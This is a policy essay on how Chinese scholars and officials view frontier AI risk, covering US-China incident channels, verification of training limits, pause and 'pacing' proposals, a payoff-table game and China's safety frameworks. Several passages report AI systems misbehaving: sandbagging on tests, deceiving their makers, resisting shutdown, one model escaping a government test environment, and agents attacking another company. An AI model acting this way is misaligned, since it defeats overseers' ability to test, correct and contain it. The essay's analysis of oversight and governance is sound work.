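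The two governments have now adopted part of this approach. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that, during Xi's visit to Washington, they had agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

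A channel works only if somebody answers, and Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. They also note that the planned system does not involve private companies, which would probably know about an accident first. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

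Some Americans share Su and Jia's doubts about going further. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice and not become a negotiation modeled on arms control. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts.

Chinese policy scholars have borrowed much less from nuclear inspection. They came closest in Shanghai in 2025, when three of them signed an IDAIS statement calling for an international body to check compliance with red lines. Scholars probably find a hotline easier to propose than inspections because it does not require any laboratory to admit foreigners.

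### What survives if the analogy fails

Zeng Yi warns that AI might escape human control and says the method needed to keep it safe is missing. Neither claim depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons. If Su and Jia are right that AI differs from nuclear technology, it could still be as dangerous, and it might be harder to control because its harms are less predictable and anyone can copy a finished model.

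Even if AI risk does not resemble nuclear risk, the two governments would also still have reason to set up an incident channel, because one might misread an accident in the other country. They would still have reason to require independent testing before release, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft.

Other conclusions do depend on the nuclear analogy. Without it, there is little reason to expect that two powers could settle the rules for everyone else, or that a treaty could permanently confine the most capable AI to a few approved countries. The idea that threats of retaliation would keep AI safe also fails, at least for loss of control. The proposal for an AI version of the IAEA partly depends on the analogy. The comparison implies that inspectors would have something like uranium to measure, and whether they would is a question about verification.

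### What inspectors would have to verify

A government will rarely accept a burdensome limit unless it can tell whether its rivals are complying, and it won't allow checks that reveal its secrets. Nuclear negotiators had to meet both conditions, and AI negotiators would too.

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what the parties promise. A government can agree to report accidents without letting in inspectors, though it could hide an embarrassing one. An agreement to test models before release needs tests that both countries accept and some assurance that the company sells the same model it submitted. A limit on training needs reliable information about chips and data centres. Nobody has a good way to check a promise to destroy a dangerous model, because a copy fits on a few storage drives.

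Limits on AI training would become harder to enforce by counting chips as training methods improved. Suppose countries agree to require outside safety tests for any model trained with more than 300,000 chip-months of computing, which is 100,000 chips running for three months. A government that hid 5,000 chips would need five years to reach that limit, so inspectors could miss a small site without much immediate danger. But if better methods later produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the hidden site could train one in six months. The limit would then have to fall, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

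The most useful advance would be a way to confirm what a data centre has been computing without seeing the model or its data. For example, chips might keep records that their owners could not alter, and inspectors could compare these with what the owners had declared. If this worked against a government trying to cheat, Su and Jia's claim that nuclear methods of control do not transfer to AI would become much weaker for frontier training, though it would remain strong for models that people had already downloaded. If ordinary computers became able to train a frontier model, Su and Jia would be right about training too.

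Inspectors would also need better tests of the models. A model can perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested, whereas inspection doesn't change the weight of plutonium. A test that reliably exposed hidden abilities would make AI inspection more like nuclear inspection. It would also help developers check whether their own models are safe.

Xue and Fu asked for more research on verification when they signed the Venice statement in 2024. Chinese and American scientists would have to do some of it together, because neither government is likely to trust a method that only the other understands. But Xiao says direct contact between the two groups is increasingly limited. She suggests online platforms or meetings in third countries, where researchers could compare methods without worrying that taking part would make it harder to travel later.

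## Whether frontier AI should be paused or slowed

Better verification would matter most for an agreement to pause or slow the training of frontier AI, because a developer that secretly broke the agreement could overtake everyone who kept it. Western campaigners and executives have proposed such limits several times since 2023. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in March 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing progress without halting it. Chinese scholars who commented on his proposal were mostly critical, in large part because he also wanted to tighten chip controls and preserve the American lead.

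### The 2023 letter

The 2023 letter asked every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The laboratories would use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. If they refused, the letter called on governments to impose the pause.

Zeng Yi signed the letter because the speed of AI development worried him. Its terms did not conflict with China's interests, since no Chinese company had a model as capable as GPT-4. Chinese developers could have kept training until they caught up, while OpenAI would have had to stop at once. Nothing suggests that Zeng signed because of this advantage.

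Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In his 2026 essay he says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection is reasonable for a pause meant only for laboratory research. But the pause was also meant to give people time to write rules, and Xue Lan's complaint that technology moves faster than regulation applied in 2023 too.

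### The 2025 statement

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The prohibition had no fixed end date and did not cover other kinds of AI. Because nobody has built a superintelligence, no country would keep one while others were barred from building it, although the leading American companies, which are probably the closest to building one, would have to stop.

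Zeng's and Xue's views are both consistent with such a ban. The world has not met the first condition, by Zeng's account of the evidence. Xue wants human engineers involved whenever AI improves itself, which would close one likely route to superintelligence. But either scholar could be very worried about AI and still prefer supervision to a ban.

Other scholars have reasons to resist a ban. Yang Qingfeng hopes that a superintelligence might solve problems people cannot, and he looks for safety in a contract with it. Wu Jing and Dong Yize regard "superintelligence" as a rhetorical tactic, so they might think a ban would give it more publicity. Dong Ting's point about competing definitions raises the more practical problem of whose scientists would decide when the ban could end. These scholars were discussing superintelligence, not responding to the statement, and their arguments may not predict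 whether they would sign it.

### Fudan scholars on Anthropic's first proposal

Anthropic had raised the idea of a pause three months before Amodei's essay. In a report on 4 June 2026, it warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. It wanted the leading laboratories to have a way to slow down or pause together, but said a pause by one company would achieve much less. Yao Xu, Zhang Ao and three colleagues at Fudan University replied in the university's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which argues in more detail than the short newspaper comments that followed in September.

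Their main practical objection is that nobody could confirm that the others had stopped. A missile silo is hard to hide, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. They add that frontier AI is moving into secret settings, citing the US Defense Department's announcement in May that eight technology companies would put AI on its classified networks. That example is weaker, because using a finished model on a classified network is different from secretly training a new one.

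Anthropic had cited the 1987 treaty in which the Soviet Union and the United States gave up intermediate-range missiles. The Fudan scholars answer that missiles changed slowly, whereas developers update their models every few weeks or months, so the models a treaty covered might be obsolete before negotiators finished it. A treaty could partly avoid this by limiting dangerous abilities instead of naming particular models. The scholars also say that no pause could cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups. This second objection is weaker for frontier models, which very few of those groups can afford to train.

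The Fudan scholars are also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. The company filed confidential papers for a stock market listing on 1 June, a week after it raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. It published its warning on 4 June and released two new models on 9 June. To show how close self-improvement was, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code its staff added to its internal software. The scholars point out that investors can also read this figure as evidence of how good the technology is. They also think it significant that Amodei, who had not joined the 2023 call, changed his position as the company prepared to sell shares.

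Anthropic is about to sell shares, which gives it a motive to advertise its power but also makes it risky to say that its main business may have to stop. The timing also fits Amodei's own explanation, that the models have changed. The Fudan scholars make a stronger point when they report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations. Other governments will find it hard to treat such a company as a neutral adviser on safety.

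The Fudan scholars conclude that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, which would be an obstacle to any pause, however fair its terms. The missile treaty is a counterexample, since both governments gave up weapons they already had, though each could watch the other destroy its weapons. The scholars do not argue that a pause would be harmful if everyone observed it.

### What Amodei asked for in September

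In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

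He writes that pacing does not mean halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
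3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, writes that the last step of Amodei's plan would include agreements with China on testing, dangerous uses and the pace of development. She objects that Amodei treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that others design, even though China already has extensive AI rules. Her objection is a fair argument for consulting China, but rules that require checking a chatbot before release don't limit how fast a company develops the next one.

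Most of the dispute was over Amodei's terms for China. The American commentator Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the lead is six months, they can take at most six months for extra safety work before China passes them.

Chip controls therefore became part of the safety plan. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He also asked for action against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He predicted that these measures would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

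His reasoning is consistent if the reader shares his fear of a Chinese lead. He thinks Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. But a reader in Beijing would see a safety plan that works better the further China falls behind.

### What the scholars said

Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, made the most careful criticism. The Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold back other countries' development. He thought using it that way would further divide global governance and leave the major powers without basic safeguards as the technology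 advanced.

Xin also said that Washington was increasingly focused on containing China and was in danger of neglecting safety, governance and long-term risks. This complaint applies better to the Americans who rejected Amodei's proposal than to Amodei himself. Xin was describing policymakers who fear that China will catch up if the United States slows down or regulates more tightly, a view he called narrow. His concern that safety was being neglected suggests that he does not think AI should develop as fast as possible.

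Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and deputy director of CISS, thinks Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology partly to protect his own company. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), she says that Chinese open-source models are challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and popularity with developers. Xiao has elsewhere urged China and the United States to address existential risk together, so her suspicion of Amodei doesn't show that she thinks the danger is imaginary.

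Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong was harsher, calling the essay "self-serving editorializing" and an attempt to hang on to a vanishing market lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Like the Fudan scholars in June, he based his argument on timing. But someone who sincerely believed that only the lead made a slowdown safe would also worry about it shrinking.

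Xin and Xiao gave their comments to a Party-owned tabloid within two days of the essay's publication, and the tabloid's editors chose which sentences to print. A scholar who liked Amodei's first step but disliked his chip controls might well appear in such an article only as a critic of the controls.

### Traders, commentators and officials

Some of the other "experts" in the Chinese press work on trade or industry. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another Global Times report, quotes two trade researchers. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a story that protects capital, and a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation said Americans always assume that other countries will do to them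 what they would do to others. But he also said that no country can handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies need to coordinate.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to slow "while they keep running". Another industry commentator, Xiang Ligang, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for both China's cooperation and restrictions on China. The two requests are compatible if the restrictions are meant as pressure, but the restrictions make cooperation harder to justify in Beijing. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for civilisation turns a company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. He also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

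Unlike these interviews, the Global Times editorial gave the newspaper's own view. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI and keep China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). But it also treated losing control of AI as a real danger, warning that excluding China would increase the risk.

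Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper sound global governance. He rejected the tone of the American debate but did not discuss embedded evaluators or speed limits. Hengesbaugh reports in *Thought for the week* that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article at about the same time calling for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI. Chinese officials were evidently willing to restrain AI in some ways but rejected an American company's plan for doing so.

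### When each country would rather run

Ma's prediction and Zhou's remark about American fears describe two different problems, and a simple game with invented numbers shows the difference. China and the United States each choose to slow down or race ahead. If both slow down on equal terms, each scores zero. If only one races ahead, it gains 2 points and the other loses 4. Each country that races ahead also lowers both countries' scores by 3 points, because it makes a catastrophe more likely.

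| | China slows | China runs |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States slows** | US 0, China 0 | US −7, China −1 |
| **The United States runs** | US −1, China −7 | US −6, China −6 |

With these numbers, each country prefers to slow if it expects the other to slow, because 0 is better than −1, and to run if it expects the other to run, because −6 is slightly better than −7. Both would like a joint slowdown, but neither will start one without some assurance that the other will slow too. Zhou described this fear that the other side will keep running. Amodei calls the possibility that China would not slow down his "toughest dilemma".

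Ma's prediction fits governments that are less afraid of AI. Suppose each country that runs adds only 1 point of danger for both. A country that runs while the other slows now scores 1, more than the zero it would get from a joint slowdown. If the other runs, it also does better by running, scoring −2 instead of −5. Both therefore run and score −2, although both would have preferred zero. Assurance is not enough here, and an agreement would also need a penalty of more than 1 point for cheating.

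The strategic problem a government faces therefore depends on how much it fears catastrophe. It prefers a joint slowdown to racing alone if it thinks the extra danger outweighs the 2 points it could gain. If it thought each racing government added more than 4 points of danger, it would slow down whatever its rival did.

In the first case, where each runner adds 3 points of danger, the agreement could include a term that preserves the American lead. Both countries would slow, but the United States would keep tightening its chip controls. If the United States gains 2 points from this and China loses 4, the same as being left behind, the joint slowdown scores 2 for the United States and −4 for China. China could score −1 by breaking the agreement, so it has good reason to cheat even though it fears catastrophe as much as before. The United States can foresee this and will run as well, which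 leaves both with −6.

China would have been better off keeping the unequal agreement than in that race. But its promise to keep the agreement isn't believable as long as it expects the United States to slow down. With these numbers, China would keep its promise only if it lost less than 1 point from the unfair term.

A serious counterargument is that if chip controls worked so well that China would fall behind even when it ran, China might score −7 by running and would then prefer the unequal agreement at −4. Anthropic makes a similar argument in a post about how the world might look in 2028. It expects to have the best chance of engaging China on safety if the United States has defended its advantage in computing power. This depends on whether the controls hold China back and how China reacts to them. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could give Beijing a reason to act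 before it lost the chance.

The game also leaves out how one country's speed affects the other's. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, partly because American companies' models would be less capable. If so, the United States would lose less than 4 points by slowing first. The argument also weakens Amodei's rule that Americans can slow only by the size of their lead.

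### Slowing down or unequal terms?

The September criticism was mostly about the terms of a pause. Xin objected to locking in an advantage and Xiao to protecting a company's position, and neither said in the published remarks that frontier AI must keep developing at full speed. The Fudan scholars' June reply is harder to classify because their doubts about verification and about states' willingness to limit themselves would also apply to an equal pause. Yao has also warned that countries have only a few years to avoid falling permanently behind, which gives him a reason to dislike a long pause on almost any terms.

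Limits that apply equally to both countries can still favour one of them. Suppose American models score 100 on some test of ability and Chinese models score 80. If both countries accept a speed limit of 10 points a year, they will reach 120 and 100 after two years, and the American lead will still be 20 points. If they instead accept a ceiling of 110, the Americans will reach it in one year at that speed and the Chinese in three, which will end the American lead. The 2023 letter proposed a ceiling, whereas Amodei wants a speed limit and chip controls.

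Different proposals could therefore show what Chinese scholars object to.

| Proposal | Effect on the American lead | What a Chinese refusal would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A speed limit for both countries, with tighter US chip controls | It probably grows | Very little, since the unequal terms could explain it |
| The same speed limit, with no new chip controls | It stays about the same | An objection either to slowing or to staying behind |
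| A shared ceiling, mutual inspection, and no new chip controls | It shrinks and may disappear | An objection to slowing itself, or to foreign inspectors |

The last proposal would be the most informative. Someone could also ask whether the scholar would accept the ceiling if inspectors never had to enter a Chinese laboratory, for example because chips reliably recorded how their owners had used them. This would separate an objection to slowing from an objection to inspectors.

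Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have already drafted a version of such a proposal. Under their agreement, a coalition led by China and the United States would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, with verification. People could keep using today's safe applications. Xin, Xiao and Yao could say which clauses they would accept. If they accepted the limits and rejected only the clauses that favoured the United States, the dispute with Amodei would be about fairness.

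Agreement would be weaker evidence than refusal, because a ceiling suits whichever country is behind. A Chinese scholar might support it to stop the Americans and let Chinese companies catch up. It is harder to know whether the same scholar would still support the ceiling once a Chinese company had reached it and wanted to go further. Amodei faces the equivalent question of whether he would support a verified joint slowdown if American companies lost their lead as a result. In his first essay, he presents the United States' ability to keep its lead as an advantage of coordinated pacing.

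Amodei (2026) does not seem to have changed his mind. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume development, and try to slow China, only if the negotiations failed. At least while an American pause lasted, Chinese critics would find it hard to call it a trick to keep ahead.

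The Chinese side has also demanded equal treatment. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said in late August that the United States must prove its companies follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before substantive talks can begin. The account does not speak for Chinese scholars, but its condition resembles Amodei's first step. If American companies let in independent evaluators, Chinese scholars could ask Chinese companies to do the same.

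A limit on one dangerous activity may be the easiest place to start. In his November essay, Amodei proposes speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, which Xue also wants to avoid. A rule requiring people to understand and approve each important step in an AI's work on its successor would apply equally to the leading country and the one behind. Neither government would have to say who should be ahead, and a Chinese scholar who rejected the rule could not easily cite chip controls as the reason.

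## How views moved after DeepSeek and the 2025 turn in US policy

In 2023, a Chinese scholar who wanted to slow frontier AI was mostly asking American companies to stop. By 2026, the same request would have applied to Chinese companies too. In the meantime, Washington turned from safety towards competition, and Communist Party publications began to print warnings about human survival. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two of the most prominent Chinese scholars, still held much the same view of the danger as they had before 2025, but by 2026 they had better evidence for it and could put it to a larger official audience. Yao Xu of Fudan did change his position, though less than the titles of his publications might suggest.

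### The debate before DeepSeek

In August 2024 Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, traced worries about frontier AI among China's leading scientists and scholars to around 2020. In 2021 the computer scientist Gao Wen and his co-authors wrote that if an AI improved itself until it far surpassed people, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. The argument was familiar abroad, but it was notable coming from Gao because he advised the government.

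Party leaders were already saying that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and China's own control over the technology. He found the first hint of a different concern in September 2021, when the science ministry committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times.

ChatGPT made the subject much more prominent. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on frontier safety with Chinese and Western scientists. In October Xue, Andrew Yao and their foreign co-authors released their paper on extreme risks. In November China and 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed the declaration of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

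Sheehan did not take the signature as proof that China's leaders shared the scientists' fears. Chinese officials had often worried about being shut out of international rule-making, which gave them a good reason to attend whatever they thought of the risk. The same doubt applies to almost everything they have said on the subject since.

By the summer of 2024, catastrophic risk had become a respectable topic in elite policy circles, and the Third Plenum had called for AI oversight. But China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. Sheehan heard scholars and policy advisers repeat an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

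### DeepSeek and Washington

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. Anyone could download the model, and it was good enough to shake financial markets around the world. According to Singer and colleagues, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping, who wanted China to spread AI quickly through its economy and depend less on foreign technology.

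That March, the Fudan philosopher Wang Xingfu described hospitals, schools, businesses and government offices already using DeepSeek's models. He thought the whole population had received an "AI enlightenment" on an unprecedented scale. The models had also alarmed American companies and investors. Wang thought cheap, freely available Chinese models threatened both the American technological monopoly and the profits investors expected from it. He also thought AI had become a crucial bargaining chip between states.

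American policy changed at the same time. Within hours of taking office, Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had set much of the government's approach to AI risk. In February Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of the same functions.

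The US remained tough on Chinese AI under Trump's second administration. According to CGAIG, the Fudan research centre where Cai Cuihong is deputy director, the administration reportedly considered banning Chinese large models outright. Chinese scholars now faced a US government that was less interested in safety than its predecessor and at least as determined to win the AI race.

These events gave Chinese scholars reasons to say both more and less about frontier risk. A dangerous failure could now happen first in a Chinese laboratory. Singer and colleagues suggest that China's leaders might find that more troublesome than an accident at an American company whose products most Chinese people cannot use. The possibility became concrete in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a British government testing environment, according to The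 Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

But China also had more to lose from restraint, because a limit on frontier training could now hold back firms that the leadership was counting on for economic growth. A scholar who asked for such a limit might also seem to be helping Washington slow Chinese AI by treaty after chip controls had failed to do so.

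The turn in US policy also gave China a chance to present itself as the responsible power, since the United States might no longer want to lead international work on AI safety. Scholars who knew the subject and spoke good English were useful for that.

A scholar can meet most of these demands at once by supporting safety research, joint testing and a larger role for the UN, while saying little about limits on Chinese developers. The 2026 Fudan report on governance trends comes close to this pattern. Such support may be sincere, since someone frightened of AI might favour all of these measures, but it is weak evidence of how frightened a scholar is.

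### Fu Ying and CnAISDA in Paris

The plan for a Chinese AI safety institute predated both DeepSeek's success and the 2025 turn in US policy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject of AI safety institutes, several Chinese panellists said they would like China to have one. Over the next few months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues write that months then passed without an official announcement.

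CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit where Vance played down safety. Xue's institute at Tsinghua was one of the side event's two hosts. Fu Ying told an audience in Paris that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. She repeated this in an article for Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* and wrote that the network had government support.

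The resemblance was limited. Britain had given its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, who tested models for dangerous abilities. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, and its website was only in English. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, did test models, but CnAISDA mainly represented China in conversations with foreigners. Its name also varied with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

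All this suggests that the government approved the network chiefly for its diplomatic uses. Singer and colleagues agree, but they also think the experts who built it are genuinely worried. Both can be true, because the experts needed official support and could offer the government people whom foreign scientists would take seriously, which it needed.

The proposals handed out in Paris were more alarming than diplomacy required. France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier without discussing whether people might lose control of advanced AI. CnAISDA's organisers asked for scientific agreement on red lines and, in the English version, "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version also mentions existential risks, but it asks only for early warning, without thresholds. That would be easier for a government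 to accept because nobody has to decide in advance when a model becomes too dangerous.

In her article, Fu doubted that scientists could easily work together amid geopolitical tensions, and she urged the leading AI powers to set aside a protected space for addressing catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that they are safer in one respect than the closed systems of leading Western companies, because outsiders can examine them and find problems.

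The argument has some merit, but it also suited China very well a few weeks after R1's release. It is hard to reconcile with the monitoring and shutdown requirements of the Venice statement, which she had signed five months earlier, and with CnAISDA's own call for the world to find ways to curb the spread of dangerous models.

Fu remained concerned about AI risk after DeepSeek gave China something to lose. In 2019 she led the drafting of principles that included safe and controllable AI, and in July 2025 she signed the IDAIS statement about AI systems that deceive their makers. DeepSeek may have changed which remedies she was ready to defend, but this is uncertain without an earlier article in which she took the opposite position on open models.

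Chinese regulators later moved somewhat closer to Bengio's position. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. In the framework, TC260 warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in a popular base model could spread to everything built on it. It proposed only a weak remedy, which was to better assess how flaws spread.

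### The same scholars before and after

Xue Lan's views do not appear to have changed much. The 2023 paper he co-wrote warned of human extinction, and in his July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily* he put loss of control first among AI's dangers. He was more specific in the interview about how people might lose control, singling out AI that improves itself. The comparison is imperfect because the paper had many authors and an academic readership, while in the interview Xue spoke only for himself and in a Party newspaper.

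Zeng Yi's statements are better evidence of whether views changed, because he was speaking for himself each time. His central claim in the *People's Daily* in January 2026 was much the same as in his 2023 speech to the UN Security Council. He mainly added evidence from tests of deceptive models.

In the *People's Daily* dialogue, Zeng's interviewer remarked that some developed countries were developing AI at full speed. Zeng replied that a country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making one safe for all of humanity would require international cooperation. He wanted an efficient international body with the power to act. He said the developed countries with the most advanced technology have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and he recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the rest of the world.

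Zeng could reasonably believe the last part, since American companies were in the lead and the initiative does call for human control, though a reader might suspect it was included to get the piece published. Zeng used diplomatic language but kept warning about the risk. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, according to Guancha.cn, Zeng said there had always been a risk that AI would replace humanity and cause its extinction.

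Yao Xu's views changed most clearly. In 2024 Yao and Zhang Ao tied existential risk to AGI or superintelligence. Two years later, Yao's team at Fudan was discussing sudden loss of control and citing tests of existing models. The team still did not regard current AI as general, so Yao may have changed his mind less about how far away AGI was than about what AI could do before then.

His recommendations changed less again. Someone who had become much more frightened might have added a point at which Chinese companies must stop.

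In April 2025, Xiao Qian wrote about rebuilding trust between China and the United States on AI. In 2026, she recommended steps the two governments could take despite distrusting each other, such as naming emergency contacts. The change was probably a practical adjustment after a year in which relations over AI remained poor. She still wanted cooperation for the same reason, that AI's gravest risks threaten both countries.

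None of these four scholars moved from alarm to reassurance after DeepSeek. One would expect that shift if Chinese concern about frontier AI had only been a way to slow the Americans down. But four prominent people are a small sample, and all of them had built part of their reputation on the subject. Scholars with less invested in it may have reacted differently.

### What officials wrote

Official language became steadily stronger over the same period. Much of the wording below comes from the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The fullest account in English of November 2026 is *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the AI safety writer jacquesthibs.

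| Date | Text or meeting | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI Safety Governance Framework | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; a call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Second framework | The same scenario after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle of preventing loss of control |
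| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| 13 September 2026 | Essay by Chen Yixin, minister of state security | No mention of human extinction |
| September 2026 | Third framework | Reports of models resisting shutdown and escaping containment; a trend towards recursive self-improvement |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival |
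| 19 November 2026 | Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen | Trump reports agreement on "joint guardrails" |

The frameworks are non-binding guidance, but TC260 turns them into technical standards, which Chinese regulators can make binding faster than American regulators usually do. The second framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and recommends that developers keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explanation that the second framework had brought AI's existential risks into policy considerations.

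That is a significant statement from a scholar close to the process, but existential risk is only one of nearly thirty risks the second framework covers, and political control of content still drives most of China's binding AI rules. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both its words and its actions. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies published more specific guidelines on AI agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour.

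Xi's sentence about human control repeats his 2023 initiative and, almost word for word, the norms that Xue's committee wrote in 2021. It matters because of the speaker and the occasion, the opening of China's largest AI conference. Safety was only one of four themes in the speech, alongside open innovation, exchange between civilisations and better global governance.

Chen's essay suggests that not all of official China was becoming anxious about extinction. According to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Chen's chief concern was social stability, which he thought deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage. His second was the theft of sensitive information through cyberattacks. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. A minister of state security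 might be expected to worry most about foreign enemies and domestic unrest, and we can't infer the science ministry's views from his essay.

*Qiushi* went further in November, warning that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is slightly ambiguous, and some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

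The leaders met a few days later, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little to these accounts.

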